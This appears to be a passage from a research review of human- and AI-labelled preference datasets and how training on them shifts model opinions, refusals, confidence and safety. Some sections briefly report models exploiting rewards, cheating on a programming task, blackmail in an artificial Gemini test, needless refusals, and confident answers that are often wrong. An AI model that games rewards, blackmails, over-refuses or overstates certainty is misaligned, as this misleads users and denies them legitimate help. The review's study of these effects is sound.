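When the candidate responses were generated independently by one model, the model learned nothing from a labeler who always favored traditional values, probably because few pairs contained a traditional response to favor. In a related test on everyday prompts, an average of 15% of sets of four independent responses included a traditional one, compared with 60% of deliberately diverse sets.

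Collecting responses from 21 models helped much less than prompting one model for diverse responses. Across two model sizes and four ways of using the labels, the diverse responses gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues write that the standard methods failed to learn these values from ordinary responses. This slightly overstates the result, since several win rates in the first two columns are above 60%.

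GPT-4o was both the labeler and the final judge, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from labels but doesn't measure what people want. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and offered them responses written to differ on these scales. In every country, people's choices were spread across all four combinations of values. The English responses of 21 recent models fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, which included only 41% of the participants. A dataset made from ordinary model responses can therefore miss preferences that many people have.

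### The penalty for sustainability

Deliberately diversifying candidate responses can also create misleading preferences. Community Alignment's 34-point penalty for sustainability, for example, probably reflects irrelevant mentions of the subject more than the labelers' politics.

In one example from Movva and colleagues, a user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or thrift shopping because sustainability should come first. In another, a beginner wanted to build a website, and the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. In a third, a user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the rejected response named environmental concerns, which are at least relevant but probably not what most people would list first.

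The rest of the profile fits this explanation. Responses also tend to lose when they emphasize technology, community, luxury, the arts, education or personal well-being. This is probably because a model instructed to represent diverse values often gave each response a theme that the user hadn't asked for, and labelers preferred the response that simply helped. People are unlikely to dislike all of these themes. There are exceptions, such as time management, which gains 8 points.

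The size of the sustainability penalty also varied significantly with labelers' politics and country. Across individual labelers, Movva and colleagues estimated a coefficient with a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If individual preferences follow a normal distribution, as their model assumes, about 10% of labelers favor responses that mention sustainability. One labeler who chose a description of a restaurant in Barcelona praised its local and sustainable ingredients. Sustainability is relevant in that context, but a reward model trained on these labels might still penalize mentioning it.

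### The mix of prompts

Prompts determine which situations the labels cover. PKU-SafeRLHF, which includes harmful requests, contrasts most clearly with the later HelpSteer sets, which leave out unsafe material. Ordinary conversations also differ in the claims users make. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted these claims by kind in three datasets, and one conversation could contain several kinds.

| Conversations with a claim about | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
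|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 91.7% | 86.4% | 59.4% |
| Morals or other people | 12.6% | 18.1% | 30.2% |
| The user's own actions or work | 47.9% | 63.9% | 69.4% |
| The user's view of themselves | 13.3% | 9.8% | 37.0% |
| The nature of AI | 6.2% | 8.9% | 2.8% |

The user's claims are valid in a larger share of conversations in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, where more are invalid. Chatbot Arena also has the largest share of users who seem closed to disagreement.

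This mix can change the profile even if nobody's taste changes. On the Arena, when users made claims that nobody could check, the more agreeable response had a margin of 17.2 points if the user seemed closed to disagreement and 5.3 if the user seemed open to it. Suppose 80% of such users were closed and the rest were open. The overall margin would be

$$0.8 \times 17.2 + 0.2 \times 5.3 \approx 14.8$$

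If the proportions were reversed, it would be about 7.7. The second dataset would look half as favorable to agreement, even though voters in both would have judged each kind of conversation the same way.

However, the mix of claims doesn't seem to explain why Community Alignment rewards agreement so little. Its overall margin is 1.5 points, and every kind of claim for which Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a margin in HH-RLHF has a larger one, so reweighting those kinds couldn't bring HH-RLHF down to the same level. Language doesn't explain the difference either, since the margin in the English part of Community Alignment is only 0.7 points.

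PRISM gives better evidence about prompts, because the same people held conversations of all three types with the same pool of models. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models separately for each type, using only participants who had completed equal numbers of each. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, where people more often asked about things like recipes and travel. Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The rankings can't establish whether participants judged controversial answers by different standards or the models behaved differently on those subjects, perhaps by refusing more often.

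When labelers write their own prompts, changing the labelers changes the prompts too. In PRISM, participants in the United States asked about abortion more than those in any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people. Kirk and colleagues also found people with different backgrounds who asked the same question, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Participants still preferred different answers when the prompts were nearly identical, so the choice of subject doesn't explain all the differences in their preferences.

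### The same pairs with different labelers

Measuring the effect of labelers alone requires different people to judge the same responses, as they did for MultiPref. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the dataset contains 10,461 pairs, each labeled by two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers. The experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field. GPT-4 Turbo also labeled the pairs.

Findeis and colleagues measured their 40 traits on about 10,000 of these pairs. They split each human group's labels into two sets, each covering all the pairs, to see how much the results varied by chance. The table shows the five traits on which the labelers differed most.

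| Trait | Strength, experts | Strength, non-experts | Strength, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26 and −0.27 | −0.31 and −0.32 | −0.32 |

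All the labelers rewarded and penalized the same traits. Non-experts generally did so more strongly than experts, and GPT-4 Turbo did so most strongly, but no difference was larger than 0.08. The strength of verbosity differs by about twice that much between MultiPref's experts (about 0.31) and Chatbot Arena (0.16), although Chatbot Arena has different prompts and responses as well as different labelers.

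Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules than experts. But on four of the five traits, experts' strengths are roughly 84% to 88% of the non-experts', and such an even reduction could have other explanations. Experts' labels may be noisier or include more ties, or experts may give more weight to something these traits capture poorly, such as accuracy in their own field.

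GPT-4 Turbo seems to have preferences of its own. It rewarded verbosity about as much as the non-experts did, but it rewarded formal language about a third more strongly and bold or italic text about a quarter more. Since another language model identified the traits, the two models may also apply similar criteria for what counts as formal.

Groups of labelers can produce similar profiles and still disagree about many individual pairs. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners at a similar rate, 8.5%.

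These disagreements mostly canceled out in the averages. Both groups in each dataset ranked the six models in the same order, though Jha calculates that a ranking of twenty models would almost certainly change. A profile is also an average over many pairs, so it can stay nearly the same even when the labels on individual pairs change.

Some of the reversals are probably noise. Across the whole dataset, the two experts who judged the same pair disagreed half the time. MultiPref has only two labelers from each group per pair, so it can't show how often two other experts would have reversed the original experts' verdict.

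Jha also had three open language models relabel a sample of MultiPref. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Findeis and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 Turbo was closer to the non-experts. But the models Jha tested were unreliable labelers, reversing their choice on 24% to 45% of the pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped.

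Few datasets allow comparisons like these. As Jha notes, only one participant rated each conversation in PRISM, and HelpSteer2's published scores don't identify the labelers. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with responses that at least ten people judged, and it records who they were. Movva and colleagues found that the preference for lists over paragraphs varied more between Community Alignment's labelers than any other preference. Labelers strongly preferred lists overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The effects of five of the 31 features varied significantly by country, and those of five varied by politics.

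A labeler's country may matter less than these results suggest. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the two value scales explained little of the difference between countries on everyday prompts, but people within each country differed widely. Hiring labelers in more countries won't necessarily capture that variety if the people hired in each country are few and similar.

### The role given to labelers

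The instructions also specify whose interests labelers should consider. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe Anthropic's paid workers as simulated users, whereas Arena voters are real ones. Community Alignment's labelers were instructed to rely "solely on your own opinion" and to rank responses by their preferences, values and interests.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these roles help explain why Arena voters favor agreement with the user more than Community Alignment labelers do. A voter who has just made a claim may enjoy being told it is right, while someone who has been thinking about values may be more critical. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. It also doesn't fully fit Community Alignment's instructions, which asked for personal opinions, not for a judgment about which values a chatbot should hold. Many of the first prompts in Community Alignment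 weren't the labeler's own, so the labeler may have had no stake in the claim.

There is firmer evidence that the wording of the question labelers are asked matters. PKU-SafeRLHF's workers sometimes chose one response as more helpful and the other as less harmful. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants in advance how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were in a chatbot, and after each conversation how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing a response. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. A constitution based on a survey of what people say they want may therefore differ from one extracted from their choices.

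When a language model does the labeling, the format of its reply can change its verdicts. Jha asked one judge model the same questions twice, once requiring the answer in a structured data format and once as a bare symbol. The two sets of labels matched on 47.2% of 500 pairs. Of the verdicts that switched from one response to the other, 146 moved from the first response to the second and 3 moved from the second to the first. The labels in a dataset like UltraFeedback may therefore depend on technical choices unrelated to the written criteria.

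### How well the evidence separates the causes

None of these studies varies all three of the prompts, responses and labelers separately. The evidence is strongest for the effect of the responses, because Zhang and colleagues changed them while keeping the prompts and labeler fixed. But their labeler was GPT-4o with a narrow instruction, and people who weigh many things at once might produce smaller differences.

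MultiPref's results suggest that replacing crowdworkers with experts changes the profile only a little. They don't show what would happen with a larger change, such as having Arena visitors judge the responses in HH-RLHF. Arena visitors and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers differ in their instructions and motives as well as their expertise.

The effect of prompts is harder to isolate, because a response to one prompt usually makes no sense as a response to another. Researchers can change the mix of prompts in an existing dataset, as in the calculation above, but if they use new prompts, the responses change too.

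A full test would need eight datasets, one for every combination of two sets of prompts, two ways of generating responses and two groups of labelers. A smaller test could still settle some questions, such as whether the Arena's votes against refusals come from its visitors' tastes or from how its models refuse and what they refuse. If paid workers relabeled a few thousand of the Arena pairs that include a refusal, following Anthropic's instructions, any change in the penalty for refusing would have to come from the labelers or their instructions.

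## What training on each dataset changes in a model

A dataset's profile shows which of two responses its labels favor, but what a model trained on it will do also depends on how the model behaved before. Preference optimization changes how likely the model is to give each response. It starts from the model that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced, and most methods penalize moving far from that model's behavior. A dataset whose labels strongly disfavor refusals will change little in a model that rarely refuses.

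### What DPO does with a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, which for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

Each fraction divides the model's current probability of writing a response by its probability after SFT, so both equal 1 when training starts. At that point the difference is zero and σ returns 0.5. Training raises the first fraction relative to the second. Pairs the model still ranks incorrectly have the most influence on each update, and pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin have very little.

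As with a reward model, whatever the two responses share roughly cancels out. If both answers to a question about immigration favor more immigration, but only the chosen one uses a bulleted list, training makes the model more likely to use bulleted lists and leaves the opinion it expresses roughly unchanged.

The constant β determines how far the model has to move to fit a label. For the formula to give the chosen response a 90% chance of winning, its probability relative to the rejected one must grow by a factor of

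$$9^{1/\beta}$$

That factor is 9 when β is 1 and about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1. If each response has 200 tokens, the model can reach the second figure by making every token about 6% more likely in the chosen response and about 5% less likely in the rejected one. Still, the model can move much further from the SFT model when β is small than when it is large.

The starting point matters too. Rafailov and colleagues build on a known result about the best possible model under this kind of penalty. If r(y) is the score of response y, that model's probabilities are proportional to

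$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The score multiplies the probability the response had after SFT. For example, if the labels multiply the odds of a supportive answer by five, a model that gave such answers 60% of the time would give them 88% of the time, while one that started at 10% would reach 36%.

### Positions on contested topics

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that models took on contested topics during SFT and preference optimization. Training started from pre-trained Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion). The test questions came from PRISM, whose participants talked with chatbots about values and controversies. The researchers turned the participants' prompts into well-formed questions, removed factual ones, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty.

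Each model answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to get the model's position on each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched GPT-4o's in 93% of a much larger sample.

For SFT, Bhatia and colleagues used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets, where 72.3% of WildChat's examples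 on the test topics were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

However, "neutral" conversations include both refusals and balanced discussions. Of the 500 the researchers examined from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the answers. A model that imitates those answers learns more to avoid questions than to express moderate opinions.

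The researchers then trained the SFT models on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO and a third method, SimPO (simple preference optimization). SimPO trains the model to give the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a fixed margin. It has no reference model, so it doesn't penalize drift from the SFT model.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization on these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift". The table shows the changes they found for UltraFeedback in the average probability of each position on three topics.

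| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
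| Climate change | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

"Minimal" fits the effect of preference optimization on abortion but not on climate change, where support rose by 0.27 with SimPO and 0.20 with PPO. Both shifts are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that the researchers cite as an effect of SFT on Alpaca. The largest change they highlight, a 0.38 rise in neutrality, still came from SFT.

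Neutrality fell in all nine rows. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the probability lost by neutral answers went to supportive ones, and opposition hardly changed. The models took sides more often, but there is little sign that they switched sides. UltraFeedback's criteria give low scores to answers that don't do what the user asked, so training on it may simply have made the models more willing to answer, which would explain part of the apparent change in opinion. The test can't show whether this happened because it counts both refusals and balanced answers as neutral.

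Bhatia and colleagues give a plausible reason why the shifts weren't larger. They measured the value gap, which is how far the chosen and rejected responses differed in their positions on the test topics. The gap was close to zero in most of the relevant pairs from both datasets. The responses differed mainly in style, such as length or tone, so a model could learn little from the labels about which position to take.

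### Pairs that take opposite sides

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset with a wide value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen2.5-72B answer each one twice, first as a strong supporter of a position and then as a strong opponent. When asked how to fight climate change, the supporter suggests ways to help, while the opponent warns about lost jobs and higher living costs. They then trained models on the same pairs, once with the supportive answers as the chosen ones and once with the labels reversed.

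The next table averages their results over all 11 topics. Each number is the change in the probability of the position the labels favored.

| Model, after SFT on WildChat | Labels favor | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | Opposition | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
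| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Opposition | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |

With DPO, reversing the labels alone moved the same model in opposite directions. The effect was clearest for the Llama model on abortion, whose probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.84 when the labels favored support, and whose probability of giving an opposing answer rose by 0.90 when they favored opposition.

Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO moves a model only partway when the labels go against what it learned in SFT. That fits the Qwen averages but not the Llama ones, and it doesn't fit the abortion results for either model. The share of answers opposing abortion rose by 0.90 for Llama, so at least nine tenths of its answers opposed abortion after DPO. The share rose by 0.62 for Qwen, so most of its answers did too.

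Their explanation of DPO also conflicts with its objective. They write that a smaller β keeps the model closer to where it started, and they report an experiment with that result. The objective implies the reverse, as the factor of 9^(1/β) shows, and they write elsewhere that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point in PPO. Their result may arise because β also multiplies the size of each update, so a larger value could move the model faster early in a run. However, the optimizers that developers normally use cancel much of that effect. Raising β is therefore the better first step for someone who wants DPO to preserve the values from SFT.

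The ranking of the three methods is also uncertain. DPO used a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which may account for much of its lead. Bhatia and colleagues instead attribute SimPO's smaller shifts to its margin, arguing that training changes the model less once the chosen response is far enough ahead, but this also happens in DPO.

PPO didn't always preserve the earlier values. In models that had SFT on Alpaca, labels favoring opposition raised opposition by an average of 0.36 with PPO and 0.27 with DPO. The published changes for Llama and Qwen are identical in every cell, so at least one set is probably a copying error. If either set is right, though, PPO can change a model's positions substantially. The experiment supports the idea that a wide value gap lets preference labels change opinions, but it doesn't show which method changes them most.

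### Refusals and safety

In the open datasets, the two responses in a pair differ in conduct much more often than in opinion, so training on these datasets can change a model's conduct more easily than its opinions. Early evidence comes from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used DPO to train a separate copy of the same chatbot on each of 14 datasets. The chatbot was Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had already gone through SFT.

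Their safety score combines two tests. One checks whether the chatbot writes hateful text about particular groups. The other checks whether it refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that look similar, so refusing everything doesn't earn a high score.

| Training data | Pairs | Safety | Truthfulness | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | | 91.8 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
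| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 20,465 | 67.3 | 58.5 | 50.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 34,269 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 500,000 | 90.4 | 62.2 | 45.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 93.1 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 92.5 | 60.3 | 45.2 |
| UltraFeedback, mean scores | 60,908 | 91.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 |

Training on Arena votes lowered the safety score by 24.5 points in one case and 33.7 in the other, while no other dataset in the table changed it by more than 1.4. Such a drop is to be expected from labels that penalize refusing more than anything else. HH-RLHF favors refusing violent and illegal requests, but the chatbot already scored above 90, so its score had little room to rise.

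The training method also affected how much safety the chatbot lost. Training on the 2023 Arena votes with PPO lowered its safety score to 79.4, a drop about half as large as with DPO. On HH-RLHF, the two methods produced scores within a point of each other.

Training on fewer than 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer raised truthfulness by 3.7 points and left safety almost unchanged. Ivison and colleagues made the pairs using the average of HelpSteer's scores, excluding verbosity. HelpSteer's labelers cared most about correctness, which fits this result, but the result comes from one model and one way of making the pairs. The clearest evidence for PKU-SafeRLHF comes from its creators, Ji and colleagues, whose trained chatbots usually beat their starting models on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

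Training on these datasets could teach the chatbot how to answer but hardly changed its factual knowledge. Its score on a broad exam of factual questions stayed within one point of where it started for all 14 datasets.

Ivison and colleagues also trained the chatbot on parts of UltraFeedback. Whether the responses came from the strongest, middling or weakest models made little difference to its average score. The prompts mattered more. Training only on the prompts from ShareGPT improved instruction-following by about six points but lowered its safety score to 87.5. Different parts of a dataset can therefore have different effects on a model's behaviour.

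Movva and colleagues later traced much of the Arena problem to a small set of votes. They trained a reward model based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on Arena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, in which the model picks the best of several responses. It was right on 8.9% of the safety questions. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model had learned to prefer the wrong responses.

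They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where WIMHF's refusal feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and its results on other abilities, including math and instruction-following, stayed within the margin of error.

The improved model still chose wrongly on more than half of the safety questions. It may also have started to favor needless refusals, because every reversed label rewards refusing, and math and instruction-following tests wouldn't detect that. The experiment didn't train a chatbot, but Ivison and colleagues had already shown that Arena votes make a chatbot less safe. A developer could start by correcting the pairs with reversed labels.

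### Overconfidence

The effect of preference labels on confidence is harder to isolate. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Most of the prompts asked the models to show how sure they were, yet the answers expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

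Plain answers can mislead people too. In an experiment with trivia questions, participants relied on answers that expressed neither confidence nor doubt nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with words like "I'm sure". A model that stops expressing doubt can therefore seem certain even if it never says it is.

Zhou and colleagues identified training on human feedback as a major cause of overconfidence in models and found that labelers were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Movva and colleagues draw on this work when they link HH-RLHF's penalty for uncertainty to overconfidence.

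The HH-RLHF chatbot that Ivison and colleagues trained gained 9 points on truthfulness, but it could also have become more overconfident. Their test counts an answer as a success only if it is both truthful and informative, so a chatbot can gain points by answering where it used to hedge, as long as enough of the new answers are right.

Later research has found similar problems with other training data. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that SFT and human feedback make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. One cause it cites is that reward models often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites an explanation that attributes the problem more to the training method. In this account, SFT tends to leave confidence in line with accuracy, while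 PPO and DPO make models overconfident as they exploit the reward.

Overconfidence can also grow without preference labels. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. The models were already overconfident on math problems, with an average gap of more than 0.3 between confidence and accuracy, and the training widened it. A model that is 90% sure of answers it gets right 60% of the time has a gap of 0.3. So although HH-RLHF's penalty for uncertainty may contribute to overconfidence, removing the penalty wouldn't solve the problem.

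### Informing and being kind

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF using short scenes from a study of politeness in people. In one scene, somebody bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tastes. The model is told how many stars the expert would privately give the cake, then picks what the expert would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

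The researchers assume that the speaker weighs three goals, so that the value of a remark u is

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\, U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\, U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The first term is high if the listener can work out the true rating from the remark. The second is high if the remark suggests a good rating, which pleases the listener. The third is high if the remark shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The researchers estimate the three weights ω from a model's choices. People who want to be both honest and kind about a bad cake tend to choose indirect remarks like "not amazing".

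Murthy and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on each dataset, once with DPO and once with PPO. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on informing the listener, and training on HH-RLHF led to more weight on pleasing them. This is consistent with UltraFeedback's scoring of responses for truthfulness and honesty, and with HH-RLHF's focus on harmlessness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of preference optimization.

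The comparison is cleaner for DPO than for PPO because all the PPO runs used the same ready-made reward model, whose own training data included parts of both datasets. The two datasets supplied different prompts and SFT examples to those runs, but not different rewards. The SFT examples were each dataset's chosen responses, so some of the difference may have arisen during SFT, before preference optimization.

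The choice between Qwen and Llama mattered more than the choice of dataset. Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did under every combination of dataset and method, and the two models did not converge during training. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model largely determines how a model's values develop during training, although the dataset has some effect.

### The influence of the base model

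Reward models show the same pattern. Developers usually make one by adapting an existing language model, which already has leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

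The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". When one developer trained a model of each kind on the same preference data, the Gemma version's top answers were variations of "Love" and the Llama version's were variations of "Freedom".

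Christian and colleagues found that the difference was already present before reward-model training, in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words. It appeared even in versions that had only been pre-trained. They also expressed the difference between the two families as a reward, using the same ratio of probabilities as DPO. The reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings they tried, with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

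To see whether preference data could remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the public Skywork collection, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Roughly 100,000 pairs from another collection largely removed the gap. A reward model based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

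Two reward models trained on the same data can therefore have different values, likely because few preference pairs contrast freedom with love, so the labels barely change the base model's original leaning. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 have far fewer than 100,000 pairs and may leave more of the base model's values in place than HH-RLHF does. The 100,000-pair threshold comes from other datasets, one kind of value and a narrow test of one-word answers, so it may not hold more generally.

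### Safety behavior from SFT

Experiments on Gemini, a large commercial model, provide further evidence that SFT matters. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied Gemini's usual SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

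The two versions of each model behaved very similarly in tests of unsafe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless ones, choices in ethical dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The researchers hadn't expected this result and caution that it may not hold for other families of models or future versions of Gemini.

The Gemini result is compatible with the large effect of Arena votes on Tülu 2, since preference data can change a model's safety behavior without having done so in every model. The Arena votes pushed against what Tülu 2 had learned in SFT, while Gemini's later training may have reinforced its SFT or had little to do with safety.

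SFT examples can also carry the effects of someone else's preference data. Many of WildChat's refusals came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. A model trained to imitate those refusals may learn the behavior OpenAI's labelers rewarded without training on any of their preference pairs.

In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that filtering out SFT examples that show an unwanted behavior often works surprisingly poorly. They studied traits that Gemini showed after SFT, including negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly artificial test.

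## What happens when datasets with conflicting preferences are mixed

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once, so the values a model learns depend on the mixture. Some of these datasets reward opposite behavior. For example, Chatbot Arena votes penalize refusals, while PKU-SafeRLHF penalizes fulfilling harmful requests. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may "wash out" in a mixture or change a model in unexpected ways, but they didn't test this.

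### How pair counts become weights

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixture of ten public datasets that the RLHFlow project used to train reward models. Ye and colleagues trained on a version with eight of these datasets, and *OpenGenAlign* (2025) drew 50,000 random pairs from that version for a baseline reward model. The shares in this table are calculated from RLHFlow's counts.

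| Dataset | Labeler | Prompts | Pairs | Share of prompts | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 63,591 | 340,025 | 19% | 40% |
| UltraInteract (reasoning problems) | GPT-4 | 76,086 | 161,927 | 23% | 19% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | People | 115,092 | 115,396 | 34% | 14% |
| Reddit | People | 31,003 | 93,301 | 9% | 11% |
| CodeUltraFeedback | GPT-3.5 | 9,938 | 50,156 | 3% | 6% |
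| HelpSteer | People | 8,592 | 37,131 | 3% | 4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, an early release | People | 6,975 | 26,874 | 2% | 3% |
| Capybara, OpenOrca and Argilla-Math | GPT-4 | 23,883 | 24,155 | 7% | 3% |

For prompts with several responses, Dong and colleagues counted every possible pair except ties, but at most five pairs per Reddit post. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt and yields more than five pairs per prompt, while HH-RLHF yields one. Ordinary training weights every pair equally, so one UltraFeedback prompt counts about five times as much as one HH-RLHF prompt.

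Using only one pair per prompt would change the mixture's values without changing any individual label. UltraFeedback's share would fall from 40% to 19%, and HH-RLHF's would rise from 14% to 34%. The share of labels that come from GPT models would fall from 68% to 52%.

Because this mixture leaves out HH-RLHF's red-teaming conversations, PKU-SafeRLHF is its only dataset devoted to harm. Most of what a reward model learns about refusing dangerous requests may therefore come from 3% of the mixture's pairs.

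### An average that no group of labelers holds

If a reward model can't tell two datasets apart, it learns an average of their preferences. For a single feature, the average effect is

$$\frac{n_1 e_1 + n_2 e_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where e₁ and e₂ are the feature's win-rate effects in the two datasets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs that the feature separates. A dataset therefore has more influence if its responses differ on the feature more often.

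Suppose a developer mixes Arena votes with PKU-SafeRLHF. On the Arena, refusing loses 31 points, and in 16% of pairs only one response refuses. In PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request loses 34 points, so refusing gains 34, and in 27% of pairs only one response fulfills the request. The calculation below treats refusing as the same feature in both datasets, although many Arena refusals are of harmless requests.

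| Arena's share of all pairs | Average effect of refusing (points) |
|---|---|
| 25% | +23 |
| 50% | +10 |
| 65% | 0 |
| 75% | −8 |
| 90% | −21 |

If Arena votes made up 65% of the mixture, the reward model would learn that refusing and complying are equally good. Neither group of labelers thinks so, but an audit of the mixture alone would find no effect, just as it would if the labelers had no preference.

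Conflicting length preferences also seem to partly cancel out in the RLHFlow mixture. The preferred response is longer by an average of 68 tokens in UltraFeedback and 85 on Reddit, but shorter by 54 in Capybara and 95 in OpenOrca. Across all pairs, it is about 35 tokens longer. Dong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between length and their reward model's scores, compared with 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an earlier model trained on fewer datasets. They suggest that the datasets with shorter preferred responses partly explain the difference, though the two models also had different base models. Mixing datasets probably helped here, because few developers want a reward model that scores responses higher just for being longer.

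### What a reward model learns when the source is hidden

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. When datasets are mixed, this can include the dataset a pair came from and the instructions its labelers followed.

They prove that ordinary Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by a voting rule, the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and that labelers compare every pair of responses equally often. Apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the ranking, the Borda count of response a is

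$$\frac{1}{|A| - 1} \sum_{b \neq a} p(a, b)$$

where A is the set of possible responses and p(a, b) is the share of labels that prefer a to b. It is the average rate at which a response beats the others.

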